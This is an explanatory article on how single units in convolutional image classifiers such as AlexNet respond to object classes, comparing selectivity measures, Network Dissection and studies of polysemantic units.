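# Class selectivity of single units in convolutional networks, and what saliency heatmaps show about them

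## What a unit, a class response and a heatmap are

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into a set of scores by passing it through a sequence of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. Training adjusts the weights in that arithmetic until the scores match the labels on a large collection of example images. The network has thousands of units between the pixels and the scores, and researchers have long tried to work out what single units represent, in particular whether a unit responds to one class of object or several. They measure how strongly the unit responds to images of each class and make heatmaps, which colour the pixels that matter for a unit's response or a class score.

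### The parts of a convolutional network

Much of this work uses AlexNet, a network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained it to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, using about 1.2 million examples from ImageNet, a collection of labelled web images. A variant of the network won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin.

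A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a toy unit with the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, which produce a sum of 0.666. The unit then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, x), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones, like this one, unchanged. A neighbouring unit with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a sum of about −3 from the same inputs, so it outputs zero.

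In a convolutional layer, the weighted sum covers only a small window, and the network repeats it with the same weights at many positions. Each filter in AlexNet's first layer, conv1, covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, which makes 363 weights, and moves across the image in steps of 4 pixels. The result is an activation map, a 55 × 55 grid with high values wherever the image resembles the pattern in the weights. In conv1 these patterns are mostly colour contrasts and edges at particular orientations. The second layer's filters run over the 96 maps from the first, and so on up to conv5, which has 256 filters. Max pooling follows conv1, conv2 and conv5, and keeps only the largest value in each 3 × 3 window of a map. It shrinks the conv5 maps from 13 × 13 to 6 × 6 and makes the result depend less on exactly where a pattern is.

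The last three layers are fully connected. Each unit in fc6 takes in all 9,216 pooled values from conv5 (6 × 6 × 256) and outputs a single number instead of a map of positions. Units in fc7 do the same with the values from fc6, and the output layer turns the values from fc7 into 1,000 class scores. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

| Layer | Units | Values per unit for one image | Receptive field (pixels per side) |
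|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 55 × 55 | 11 |
| conv2 | 256 | 27 × 27 | 51 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 |
| conv5 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 163 |
| fc6 | 4,096 | 1 | whole image |
| fc7 | 4,096 | 1 | whole image |
| output | 1,000 | 1 | whole image |

Studies differ in what they count as a unit. Krizhevsky and colleagues count every position in every map as a separate neuron, which gives 43,264 neurons in conv5. Feucht and Bau note that most studies of selectivity count a whole filter as one unit. By that count, conv5 has 256 units and AlexNet has 9,568 hidden units. Each conv5 unit then has 169 values for one image, so a researcher who wants a single response has to reduce them to one number, commonly the largest value or the average.

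The receptive field in the last column is the region of the image that can influence one value. It grows with depth, because each window covers values that already summarise windows below. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives its width from the window widths k and the step sizes s of the layers up to layer L:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

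In AlexNet, the receptive field of a conv1 unit is 11 pixels wide. Pooling adds (3 − 1) × 4 = 8 pixels and conv2 adds (5 − 1) × 8 = 32, which makes 51. After the last pooling layer the width is 195 pixels, most of the 224-pixel input width.

Each output unit is assigned a class before training. One unit might be assigned to "tiger shark", for example, and training raises its probability on images with that label. Hidden units have no assigned class. Training gives them whatever weights help the outputs, so researchers have to find out by experiment what they respond to. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained AlexNet's architecture to recognize 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without any object labels. Human raters still found hidden units for which the images that activated them most strongly shared an object, such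 as a lamp.

A unit's response to a class is the set of values the unit takes over the images of that class, which studies often summarise by the mean. Class selectivity compares this response with the unit's response to other classes. Several formulas exist for this comparison, and they can give very different results for the same unit.

### Tuned cells and grandmother cells

The question of what a single unit responds to comes from neurophysiology. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported cells in the cat's visual cortex that fired for a bar or edge of light at one orientation, in one small part of the visual field. Neuroscientists call such a cell "tuned" to its preferred stimulus. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) summarises the view that grew out of this work, in which cells further along the brain's route for recognising objects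 respond to larger regions and more complex patterns, until some fire for one particular object almost regardless of how it looks.

How selective single cells are has been disputed for decades. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT a story about a neurosurgeon who cured a patient's obsession with his mother by removing several thousand "mother cells" from his brain, and then moved on to grandmother cells. The story was a joke, but "grandmother cell" became the name for the view that one cell stands for one object or person, which few wanted to defend. On the rival view, distributed representation, a pattern of activity across many cells stands for the object, and no single cell means much without the others. The strongest evidence for very selective cells came in 2005, when Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from patients with epilepsy and found a cell that fired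 for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. The experiment could not rule out that other cells did the same, or that this cell would also fire for someone whose picture was not shown. Feucht and Bau point out that Gabriel Kreiman, who worked on the experiment, has since come to doubt this line of work.

The same question arises for convolutional networks, whose design comes partly from neuroscience. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, liken a convolutional filter to Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, which respond to a line at one place, and max pooling to complex cells, which respond to the line anywhere within a small range. They say the great advantage of studying artificial networks is that a researcher can record every unit on every training image, which nobody can do in a brain.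 AlexNet's output units are grandmother cells by design, one per class, so the dispute is about the hidden units. Neuroscience also raises the doubt that a selective unit could be easy to describe but matter little. According to Barrett and colleagues, recent recordings suggest that clearly tuned cells are fairly uncommon, and that cells with ambiguous tuning carry a good deal of the information an animal needs for its task.

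### Three meanings of "encode"

A paper's claim that a unit encodes dogs may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

It may mean that images of dogs excite the unit. Recordings of the unit's activation provide direct evidence about this. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) ran about 10 million image regions through a network of AlexNet's design, sorted them by the activation of one unit in the last pooling layer, and displayed the top-ranked regions. Activation maximisation instead synthesises an image that excites the unit, starting from an arbitrary image and altering it step by step to increase the unit's activation. Both methods show what excites the unit most strongly, but not how it responds to the many ordinary dog pictures further down the ranking.

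"Encode" may also refer to the pixels from which the unit computes its value in a given image. These pixels lie within the receptive field, but most of that field contributes little. Zhou and colleagues measured this by taking the images that most excited a unit, covering a patch of 11 × 11 pixels, and recording how much the activation changed. They repeated this at about 5,000 positions on a dense grid in each image. The patches that changed the activation most show which pixels mattered most to the unit. Averaged over images, the region that mattered to units in the last pooling layer was about 70 pixels wide, against a theoretical 195, or roughly an eighth of the area. In the first pooling layer the two widths nearly agreed, at 18 and 19 pixels. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) derives a compatible result mathematically. It shows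 that in deep networks influence falls off from the centre of the field roughly as a bell curve, so the effective field is only a fraction of the theoretical one. (Some authors use "effective receptive field" for the whole theoretical region.) Heatmaps in general, including Zhou's occlusion maps for hidden units, are evidence about these source pixels.

The third possibility is that later layers use the unit's value to recognise dogs. Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, call the set of neurons that receive a neuron's output its projective field. They take the term from Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski, who argued in 1988 that what a neuron does depends on its projective field as well as its receptive field. The use of a unit in fc7 is easy to trace because each class score is a weighted sum of the fc7 values, so the unit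 contributes its activation times one weight. A unit in conv5 passes through two more layers of ReLUs, so the weights alone don't determine its effect on a class score. Researchers then set the unit to zero, which is called ablation, and measure what the network gets wrong. Feucht and Bau describe a scene classifier in which removing a single "snow" unit lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%.

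The three answers may not match. For example, the images that activate a conv5 unit most strongly might all show sailing boats, while the unit's value in each image comes from the strip of water below the hull and its main effect on the output is to lower the score for trucks. The label "boat unit" would fit the recorded activations but mislead readers about which part of the image drives the unit and how the unit affects the output.

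### Units that respond to several classes

Many hidden units respond to more than one class, and the reasons differ.

The classes may share a visible feature. Girshick and colleagues show units that respond to dot arrays, shiny reflections and text, which all occur on many kinds of object. Classes can also share wheels or fur. In the scene network of Zhou and colleagues, sharing is almost inevitable because a lamp can be in a bedroom or a living room. A unit that detects lamps well will therefore look unselective to anyone who sorts its responses by type of room.

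The classes a unit responds to may instead belong to a broader category. ImageNet has separate classes for many dog breeds, so a unit that responds to dogs in general would respond to dozens of classes. It is often hard to distinguish such a unit from one that responds to a shared feature, since dogs also share muzzles and fur. Testing the unit on pictures with fur but no dog, such as a bear or a fur coat, and on pictures of a hairless dog would help tell the two apart.

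The classes may also have nothing evident in common, as when one unit responds strongly to both cars and cats. Researchers call such units polysemantic. One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by representing each feature with a combination of units. Whether a unit seems polysemantic depends on what a person can see and name. Zhou and colleagues asked crowd workers to name the common theme in the 60 image segments that most excited each unit and to mark the segments that did not fit. In each layer, about 60% of units had a theme that covered more than three quarters of their segments. The rest may include polysemantic units, but also units with a regular pattern that the workers had no word for. Feucht and Bau make the general point that a network's features need not match the descriptions people bring to them.

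Class labels are not enough to distinguish a fur unit, a dog unit and a polysemantic unit, because all three can show the same high response to four classes out of 1,000.

### Gradients and heatmaps

A heatmap seems to offer the missing information, and most heatmap methods start from a gradient. The gradient of a number the network computes, such as a class score or a unit's activation, lists how sensitive that number is to each input. Each sensitivity is how much the number would change, per unit of change in the input, if that input alone changed very slightly. In Feucht and Bau's toy unit, the sensitivity to the last input is its weight, 1.01, so raising that input from 0.60 to 0.61 raises the output by about 0.01. For AlexNet, the gradient has 150,528 entries, one for each colour value of each pixel, and one backward pass through the layers can compute them all. The sensitivities hold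 only for tiny changes. If the ReLU holds a unit at zero, every entry in that unit's gradient is usually zero, even when a larger change to the image would activate the unit. A heatmap method uses the gradient, or another calculation such as occlusion, to give each pixel or region one score, which the heatmap shows as brightness or colour. The bright pixels are meant to be the ones that mattered to the chosen number, for this image and this network.

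If that claim holds, heatmaps could show whether a unit that responds to several classes detects one shared feature or several unrelated ones. On pictures of a bear, a dog and a fur coat, a fur unit's maps should all highlight the fur, while a polysemantic unit's maps for cars and cats should highlight things that don't resemble each other. This inference requires maps that reflect the unit's own computation. A method that highlighted the outlines of whatever was in the picture would also mark a car's contours and a cat's, whichever unit it was applied to.

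## Measuring how selective a unit is for one class

A researcher can measure a unit's activations without a heatmap by running labelled images through the network and recording the unit's value for each one, then compare the values across classes. The hard part is reducing what may be hundreds of thousands of values to a single score.

### Comparing class averages

One widely used measure compares means. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, modelled it on the selectivity indices that neuroscientists use for cells. They averaged each activation map to get one value per image, averaged those values over the test images of each class, and computed

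$$\text{mean index} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

where $\mu_{max}$ is the mean for the class with the highest mean and $\mu_{-max}$ is the mean over all the other classes. The index is 0 for a unit with the same average activity for every class, and 1 for a unit that is active for one class only. Gale and colleagues call it class-conditional mean activation selectivity, or CCMAS. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) uses the same formula, and so does *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), which applies it to a 50-layer network, ResNet-50, throughout its training on ImageNet.

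The index can be high for a unit that responds to many classes, because $\mu_{-max}$ spreads a few strong responses over all the classes that got none. Suppose a unit responds at 1 to k out of C equally frequent classes and at 0 to the rest. The mean for the other classes is then (k − 1)/(C − 1), and the index works out as

$$\frac{C - k}{C + k - 2}$$

A unit that responds equally to ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and only to those, scores 990/1,008, or 0.98. A unit that responds equally to 100 of them scores 0.82. In a network with only ten classes, a unit that responds equally to two scores 0.80. A score of about 0.8 can therefore mean that a unit responds to 100 classes or to just two, depending on how many classes the network has.

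Gale and colleagues checked for this in AlexNet by computing the index a second time, for the class with the second-highest score. The two values were almost the same, although the second should be much lower if a high index meant a preference for one class. The averages for the best and second-best classes were 0.491 and 0.464 in conv5, 0.844 and 0.821 in fc6, and 0.848 and 0.831 in fc7. Unit 0 in fc7 (written fc7.0) scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. By the formula above, a unit that responded equally to about 86 classes would get the fc6 average of 0.844.

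The index can also be too low. If a unit gives about 0.8 to every image from nine classes and 0.9 to every image from a tenth, it scores 0.06, although its value separates the tenth class perfectly. Gale and colleagues use a similar example, along with an opposite one in which a unit responds to only one image out of 1,000 and scores a perfect 1. Because the index is a ratio, it also doesn't measure how strong the responses are. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues computed it for small networks with ten classes in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) and found that the units most selective for a class were not always the most active for it.

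Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low index, so they repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the image's class. The two measures can rank units in opposite orders. An all-or-nothing unit that responds to one of 1,000 classes has an index of 1 but supplies only about 0.01 bits per image on average, because it rarely responds. One that responds to 500 of the classes has an index of 0.33 but supplies a full bit. The measures also diverged in networks that Morcos and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Batch normalisation, a step that standardises each unit's values during training, lowered the units' mean index and raised their mutual information. A low index is therefore poor evidence that a unit gives the later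 layers no information about class.

### Ranking the images

The other class-based measures use only the order in which images excite the unit. One picks a class and a threshold and sorts the images into four groups: images of the class above the threshold (true positives, TP) or below it (false negatives, FN), and images of other classes above it (false positives, FP) or below it (true negatives, TN). Then

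$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN + FP}$$

Precision among the 60 most activating images sets the threshold just below the sixtieth image. It comes from the crowd-worker ratings of Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, who called a unit a detector if more than 75% of its top segments fitted an object theme. Gale and colleagues replaced the raters with ImageNet's labels and took the largest share that any one class had among the top 60. This version is stricter for units that respond to broad categories. If the top 60 images show dogs of twelve breeds, five of each, raters would give the unit a precision of 1 for "dog", but using the labels, its precision would be 0.08. Neither version uses images below rank 60.

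For recall at perfect precision, one starts with the image that excites the unit most and moves down the ranking until an image from another class appears. The score is the share of the class's images passed on the way:

$$\text{recall at perfect precision} = \frac{\text{images of the class ranked above every other image}}{\text{all images of the class}}$$

A score of 1 means that every image of the class activates the unit more than any other image does, which is the strict definition of a grandmother cell. A single image from another class can lower the score sharply if it activates the unit strongly, so Gale and colleagues also computed recall at 95% precision, which tolerates a few such images.

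Informedness uses the whole ranking:

$$\text{informedness} = \text{recall} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

Informedness is also recall minus the false-positive rate, since the false-positive rate, the share of other-class images above the threshold, is 1 − specificity. Gale and colleagues computed informedness for each class at every threshold and kept the highest value. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for a unit that does no better than chance. Recall is calculated only from images of the class and the false-positive rate only from the other images, so informedness does not depend on how common the class is, unlike precision, which depends on it heavily.

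### AlexNet under the different measures

To compare the measures on the same units, Gale and colleagues ran ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They analysed 233 units in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7, which is about 90% of the units in conv5 and 60% of those in fc6 and fc7. Using only correctly classified images probably makes the units look more selective than they are, because the network is more likely to misclassify an image when the units that usually respond to its class have low activations.

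None of the sampled units was a grandmother unit. In fc7, 1,487 units had a mean index above 0.9, about two thirds of the sample, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision in any layer was 0.08, for fc7.255, a unit with a mean index of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97 for Monarch butterflies. At least one image from another class activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the Monarch images did.

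A unit that is selective by one measure is often not selective by another. For each layer, the table shows the hidden unit with the highest mean index and the one with the highest precision, this time calculated among the top 100 images.

| Unit | Mean index | Precision (top 100) |
|---|---|---|
| *Highest mean index in its layer* | | |
| conv5.78 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| fc6.582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| fc7.31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
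| *Highest precision in its layer* | | |
| conv5.0 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| fc6.1199 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| fc7.255 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Of the 100 images that activate unit fc6.582 most strongly, only one comes from the class with the highest mean activation. Gale and colleagues attribute such cases to the large number of images that leave a unit at zero. If most images don't activate the unit, a class whose images usually activate it moderately has a mean far above the rest, even though hundreds of images from other classes activate it more strongly. Across all units, the correlation between precision and the mean index was 0.38, and informedness had a correlation of about 0.15 with each.

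### The Monarch unit and its false alarms

Gale and colleagues examine unit fc6.1199 most closely. Of the 60 images that activate it most strongly, 59 show Monarch butterflies, so it easily passes the 75% criterion. But the set contains 1,241 Monarchs, and those 59 are only 5% of them. The others are spread over the unit's whole range. Their average activation is 39.2, against a maximum of 95, and 72 of them don't activate the unit at all. The unit clearly responds more strongly to Monarchs than to other classes, but a zero or moderate activation isn't enough to tell whether an image shows one.

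The unit's informedness peaks at 0.82, but Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images above the threshold for that peak are false alarms. They also report more than 99% false alarms for unit 3290, another Monarch unit, whose informedness of 0.91 is the highest in the sample. The lowest percentage they found for any unit was 96%.

Gale and colleagues use "false alarm rate" in two senses in their peer-reviewed manuscript. In the methods section, it is the proportion of images from other classes that lie above the threshold, which is the false-positive rate. In the results section, it is the proportion of images above the threshold that come from other classes, which is 1 − precision. The 99% figure cannot be a false-positive rate, because recall cannot exceed 1 and an informedness of 0.82 therefore limits the false-positive rate to 0.18. The 72 Monarchs at zero lower that limit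 to 0.122, because they hold recall to at most 1,169/1,241, or 0.942, at any useful threshold.

In the second sense, the figure is nearly right. The set has 720,295 non-Monarch images, and 12.2% of them is about 88,000. With 1,169 Monarch images, this means that at most 98.7% of the images above the best threshold are false alarms. The same calculation for unit 3290 gives at most 98.1%. Counting every image with an activation above zero, instead of only those above the best threshold, gives just over 99% for fc6.1199, which may be where the figure came from.

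The slip is small, and it matters less than how the percentage depends on the image set. Only one image in 581 is a Monarch, so images of other classes will outnumber Monarchs above almost any threshold that catches most of them. Even if a unit exceeded its threshold for every Monarch and for only 1% of other images, 85% of the images above the threshold would be false alarms. On a set with as many Monarchs as other images, at most about 11% of the images above the threshold for fc6.1199 would be false alarms. The difference between 11% and 99% comes mostly from how rare Monarchs are in ImageNet, and very little of it comes from the unit. Still, the high percentage means that a value above this threshold is not enough on its own to conclude that a picture shows a Monarch.

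Gale and colleagues conclude that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. If a detector has to separate a class from everything else, the 8% recall at perfect precision and the Monarch images that produced zero activation support this conclusion for the AlexNet units they sampled, and neither result depends on the disputed percentage. They concede, though, that what counts as a detector is partly a matter of terminology, and mention a milder standard: at some threshold, the unit should catch more than half of the class and have more hits than false alarms. To meet it, fc6.1199 would have to catch at least 621 Monarchs and fewer non-Monarch images than Monarchs. The reported figures don't show whether such a threshold exists. The false-alarm figures are for the threshold that maximises informedness, which weighs the two kinds of error without regard to how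 rare the class is, and a higher threshold could do better on this standard. The recall figures are for 100% and 95% precision, but the standard requires only a precision above 50%.

### How many classes a unit's top images come from

Most units are much less specialised than fc6.1199. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity*, counted classes in VGG-M, a network of similar design to AlexNet with 512 units in each of its last three convolutional layers. For each unit they took the N = 100 image crops that excited it most and weighted each crop by its activation relative to the unit's maximum. They then found M, the smallest number of classes that together account for a chosen share of the total weight. Their index is

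$$\gamma = \frac{N - M}{N - 1}$$

which is 1 if one class is enough and 0 if it takes 100. In the results they set the share to 100%, so M is simply the number of different classes among the top 100 images.

In conv3, about 5% of the units were fairly selective by this index. In conv5, more than half scored above 0.6, so their top images came from fewer than about 40 classes, and a fifth had top images from fewer than 20. Some units were almost entirely specific to one class, such as a ladybug unit in conv5 and, as early as conv2, a digital-clock unit.

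Rafegas and colleagues regard 40 classes out of 1,000 as very selective, which it is compared with chance, since 100 images drawn at random would come from about 95 classes. But the count also means that many conv5 units respond most strongly to images from dozens of classes. This is direct evidence that units respond to several classes, and unlike the mean index, it gives the number of classes. However, it covers only the top 100 images, so a unit could have a score of 1 for ladybugs and still respond quite strongly to thousands of other pictures.

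A count of 30 classes may also mean 30 breeds of dog or 30 unrelated things. To help distinguish these cases, Rafegas and colleagues show two word clouds for a unit, one with the names of the classes among its top images and one with broader categories from ImageNet's class hierarchy. A reader can then see whether the unit specialises in something more general than any one label. Checking this for every unit in a network requires images labelled with more than their output class.

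### Matching units to objects and parts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) uses such labels. They come from Broden, a set of images the team assembled in which people had outlined objects, parts of objects and materials pixel by pixel. Broden also has labels for textures, scenes and colours, and covers 1,197 concepts in all. A unit's best match can therefore be "wheel" or "chequered", even if the network was never trained to name it.

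The method treats each convolutional unit as if it were a program for outlining one concept. It collects the unit's activation maps for all the images and finds the threshold that only 0.5% of the values exceed. It then enlarges each map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. For each concept, it compares the marked pixels M with the pixels L that people labelled, over all images x that have labels of the same type:

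$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L(x)|}$$

The overlap score, or intersection over union, is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

The threshold of 0.04 is low in absolute terms, since two equally large regions with that score share only about 8% of their pixels. It is still well above chance. For a concept that covers 0.5% of all pixels, a unit that fired at random would score about 0.0025, a sixteenth of the threshold. Large concepts can't produce high scores, because the marked region is so small. If a concept fills an eighth of all pixels, even a unit whose marked pixels all lie inside it scores only about 0.04. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of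 the networks.

Bau and colleagues tested whether units match concepts only because there are 1,197 concepts to choose from. They rotated the representation by replacing the 256 units in conv5 of a scene-trained AlexNet with 256 random mixtures of those units, which preserve all the information in the layer. (Under the definition in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which covers any single number computed from the input, each mixture is also a unit.) Given the same concepts, the mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct ones than the original units did. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, the extended version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also retrained the layers above a rotated representation. The network classified scenes about as well as it did without the rotation, with 51.7% accuracy against 51.9%. The matches to concepts are thus a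 property of the individual units that training produced, and classification accuracy alone would not reveal them.

Zhou and colleagues found that raters accepted descriptions for 194 of the 256 conv5 units, and 114 of those descriptions named an object. When other raters saw a unit's 15 top images with the active patches highlighted, they accepted 71% of the conv5 labels from Network Dissection, compared with 91% of the labels that people had written. The figure was 75% for object units and 39% for texture units. Like precision, these ratings don't show how a unit responds to other images, because the raters saw only the images that excited it most.

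Gale and colleagues looked further down the ranking, testing 49 units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in two deeper networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, on 100,000 ImageNet photographs. These included 300 pictures from ImageNet's three bus classes (school bus, trolleybus and minibus). For each network, the table shows the unit that Gale and colleagues singled out for its overlap score and the unit with the most buses among its top 100 images.

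| Network and training set | Unit | Overlap with "bus" | Buses in top 100 | Mean index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 494 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.52 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 582 | 0.08 | 58 | 0.70 |
| GoogLeNet, Places365 | 824 | 0.17 | 27 | 0.55 |
| VGG-16, Places365 | 20 | 0.15 | 53 | 0.82 |

Places365 is a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. All 49 units had a higher average for buses than for other images, but none had 60 buses in its top 100. Unit 494 is the most awkward case for Network Dissection. It has the highest bus overlap of any unit in its network, and its average for buses is three times its average for everything else, but the 100 pictures that activate it most include no buses, so "bus detector" is a misleading name for it. The VGG-16 unit is more selective than its failure to reach 75% suggests, since buses make up 0.3% of the pictures and 53% of its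 top 100. Zhou and colleagues report better bus units, with overlaps above 0.25, in ResNet and DenseNet, two networks that Gale and colleagues did not test.

The strongest evidence on the other side is an aeroplane unit reported in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). The team compared units in a VGG-16 trained on Places365 with 1,825 concepts, using a computer-vision model instead of people to outline the concepts in each image. The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. None of the training labels was "airplane", although scenes such as airfields, hangars and runways often contain one. Unit 150 still had an overlap of 9% with aeroplanes. The team then tested the unit on ImageNet, whose images and classes the network had not been trained on. A threshold on the unit's peak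 activation distinguished airliners and warplanes from the other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, so this result converts to an informedness of 2 × 0.856 − 1, or 0.71. The Monarch unit that Gale and colleagues present as a failed detector has an informedness of 0.82. The comparison is rough, because they chose the best class and threshold for each unit using images that AlexNet had classified correctly, whereas unit 150 was tested on an unfamiliar collection. But the two sides are evidently describing units of similar quality. Aeroplanes are also rare in ImageNet, making up two of its 1,000 classes. If the recall and specificity of unit 150 were both 85.6%, about 99% of the ImageNet pictures above its threshold would show something other than an aeroplane, a similar error rate to the Monarch unit's.

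The aeroplane unit gives a reason to doubt output classes as the test of selectivity. Like a lamp detector, it would look unselective if measured against scene labels. Similarly, a unit that detected spoked wheels perfectly would have many false alarms for "bicycle". Gale and colleagues allow for something like this when they suggest that fc6.1199 responds to an unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other things. Ablation experiments like those in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) can test whether the network relies on such units.

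However, Network Dissection can also obscure multiple responses, because it keeps only the best match when a unit exceeds the threshold for several concepts. Zhou and colleagues show a GoogLeNet unit that is active on both horses and dogs, and another that is active on both jets and white ellipsoids, but each is counted as a detector for only one concept.

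## Units that respond to unrelated kinds of image

GoogLeNet also contains the best-known example of a unit with apparently unrelated triggers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe unit 55 of its layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. (They call the network InceptionV1, its other name.)

Polysemantic units, which respond to unrelated kinds of image, differ from units that respond to several forms of one thing. For example, one network has a unit for dog heads that responds whether the head faces left or right. Earlier units detect the two orientations separately, and the later unit combines them. Olah and colleagues call any unit with several triggers multifaceted, whether or not the triggers are related. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the idea to Nguyen and colleagues, who described multifaceted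 units in 2016 and showed one with unrelated triggers in their supplementary material.

Polysemantic units make a network's weights harder to interpret. If a unit that responds to five unrelated kinds of image feeds into another unit that also responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

### The evidence for the cat-and-car unit

Olah and colleagues argue that unit 55 responds to distinct cat and car features, rather than to some subtle property that cats and cars share. They base this on images synthesised by activation maximisation, which contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Every detail in these images is there because it increased the unit's activation. Photographs can't establish which details a unit responds to, since a unit whose top photographs all showed cats and cars might be responding to driveways in the photographs.

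The synthesised images rule out a shared background, but they are weaker evidence against a shared shape. The front of a car has two round lights with a grille between them, much as a cat's face has two round eyes with a nose between them, so a unit that detected this arrangement would respond to both. The furry legs count against this explanation because they lack that arrangement. A direct test would use drawings of the arrangement without fur or metal, and photographs of cats with their eyes covered. Olah and colleagues use drawn test images for the network's curve-detecting units, but they report no such test for unit 55.

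The connections between two layers give better evidence that the network mixes cars with dogs. Layer mixed4c contains a unit that detects cars by responding to wheels in the lower part of its receptive field and car windows in the upper part. The next layer has no equivalent car unit, and the weights spread the car signal over several units that otherwise respond mainly to dogs. A property shared by cars and dogs can't easily explain this, because the network has already separated cars from other things before it combines them with dogs.

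### Sorting a unit's triggers into groups

A few striking examples don't show how common such units are, so later studies automatically sort the images that excite each unit. They take the images that excite the unit most, convert each one into a list of numbers, group images with similar lists, and check whether the groups are distinct.

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) separated the kinds of image that excite single units in a late layer of Inception V3, a successor to GoogLeNet. They ran 130 images from each ImageNet class through the network, took the 100 that most excited a unit, and described each image by the average activations of all 2,048 units in the layer. To find the number of groups, they used a clustering algorithm that repeatedly merged the closest images and groups until the remaining groups were further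 apart than a chosen threshold. They then used a second algorithm, k-means, to sort the images into that many groups, and removed images that fitted their group poorly and groups of fewer than five images. They averaged the activations in each remaining group and scaled the result to length 1 to get what they call a concept vector, a combination of units that represents one kind of image that excites the original unit.

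Unit 35 yielded a group of apples and a group of sports scenes, along with three net-like images that were too few to keep. Only 52 of its 100 images remained after the clean-up, so the two groups cover about half of the images that activated the unit most. Unit 1 responded to underwater scenes, which split into scuba divers and general views such as coral. These two groups merged at a higher threshold, so the number of kinds of image a unit appears to respond to depends partly on the threshold the researcher chooses.

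Eight people then judged images that matched the concept vectors. They always spotted an image that belonged to a different vector, and they agreed with the proposed labels 97% of the time. This shows that each group has a theme people can recognise, but two groups from the same unit could still share something the judges did not notice.

Describing an image by a whole layer's activations has a drawback, because these reflect everything in the picture. Two photographs that excite a unit for the same reason can look far apart if one also contains a boat and the other an aeroplane. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, therefore described each image by what contributed to the unit's own activation. For each unit i in the layer below, they multiplied its activation A by the gradient of the target unit k:

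$$R_i = A_i \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

Suppose a target unit takes input from a fur unit with a weight of 0.5 and from a gloss unit with a weight of 0.8. A picture of a boar might activate the fur unit at 4 and the gloss unit at 0, which gives contributions of 2 and 0. A picture of a lipstick might activate them at 0 and 2.5, which gives 0 and 2. The target unit's activation is 2 both times, but it comes entirely from the fur unit for the boar and from the gloss unit for the lipstick. A boat in the background changes nothing if the units that respond to boats have zero weight.

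Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, using the top 100 images for each unit and k-means with two groups. The table shows how they describe some of the units that split most clearly.

| Unit | One group | The other group |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | lipstick | wild boar |
| 1381 | printed letters | orcas |
| 915 | badgers | ketchup and mustard on hot dogs |
| 916 | two dogs | bird wings |

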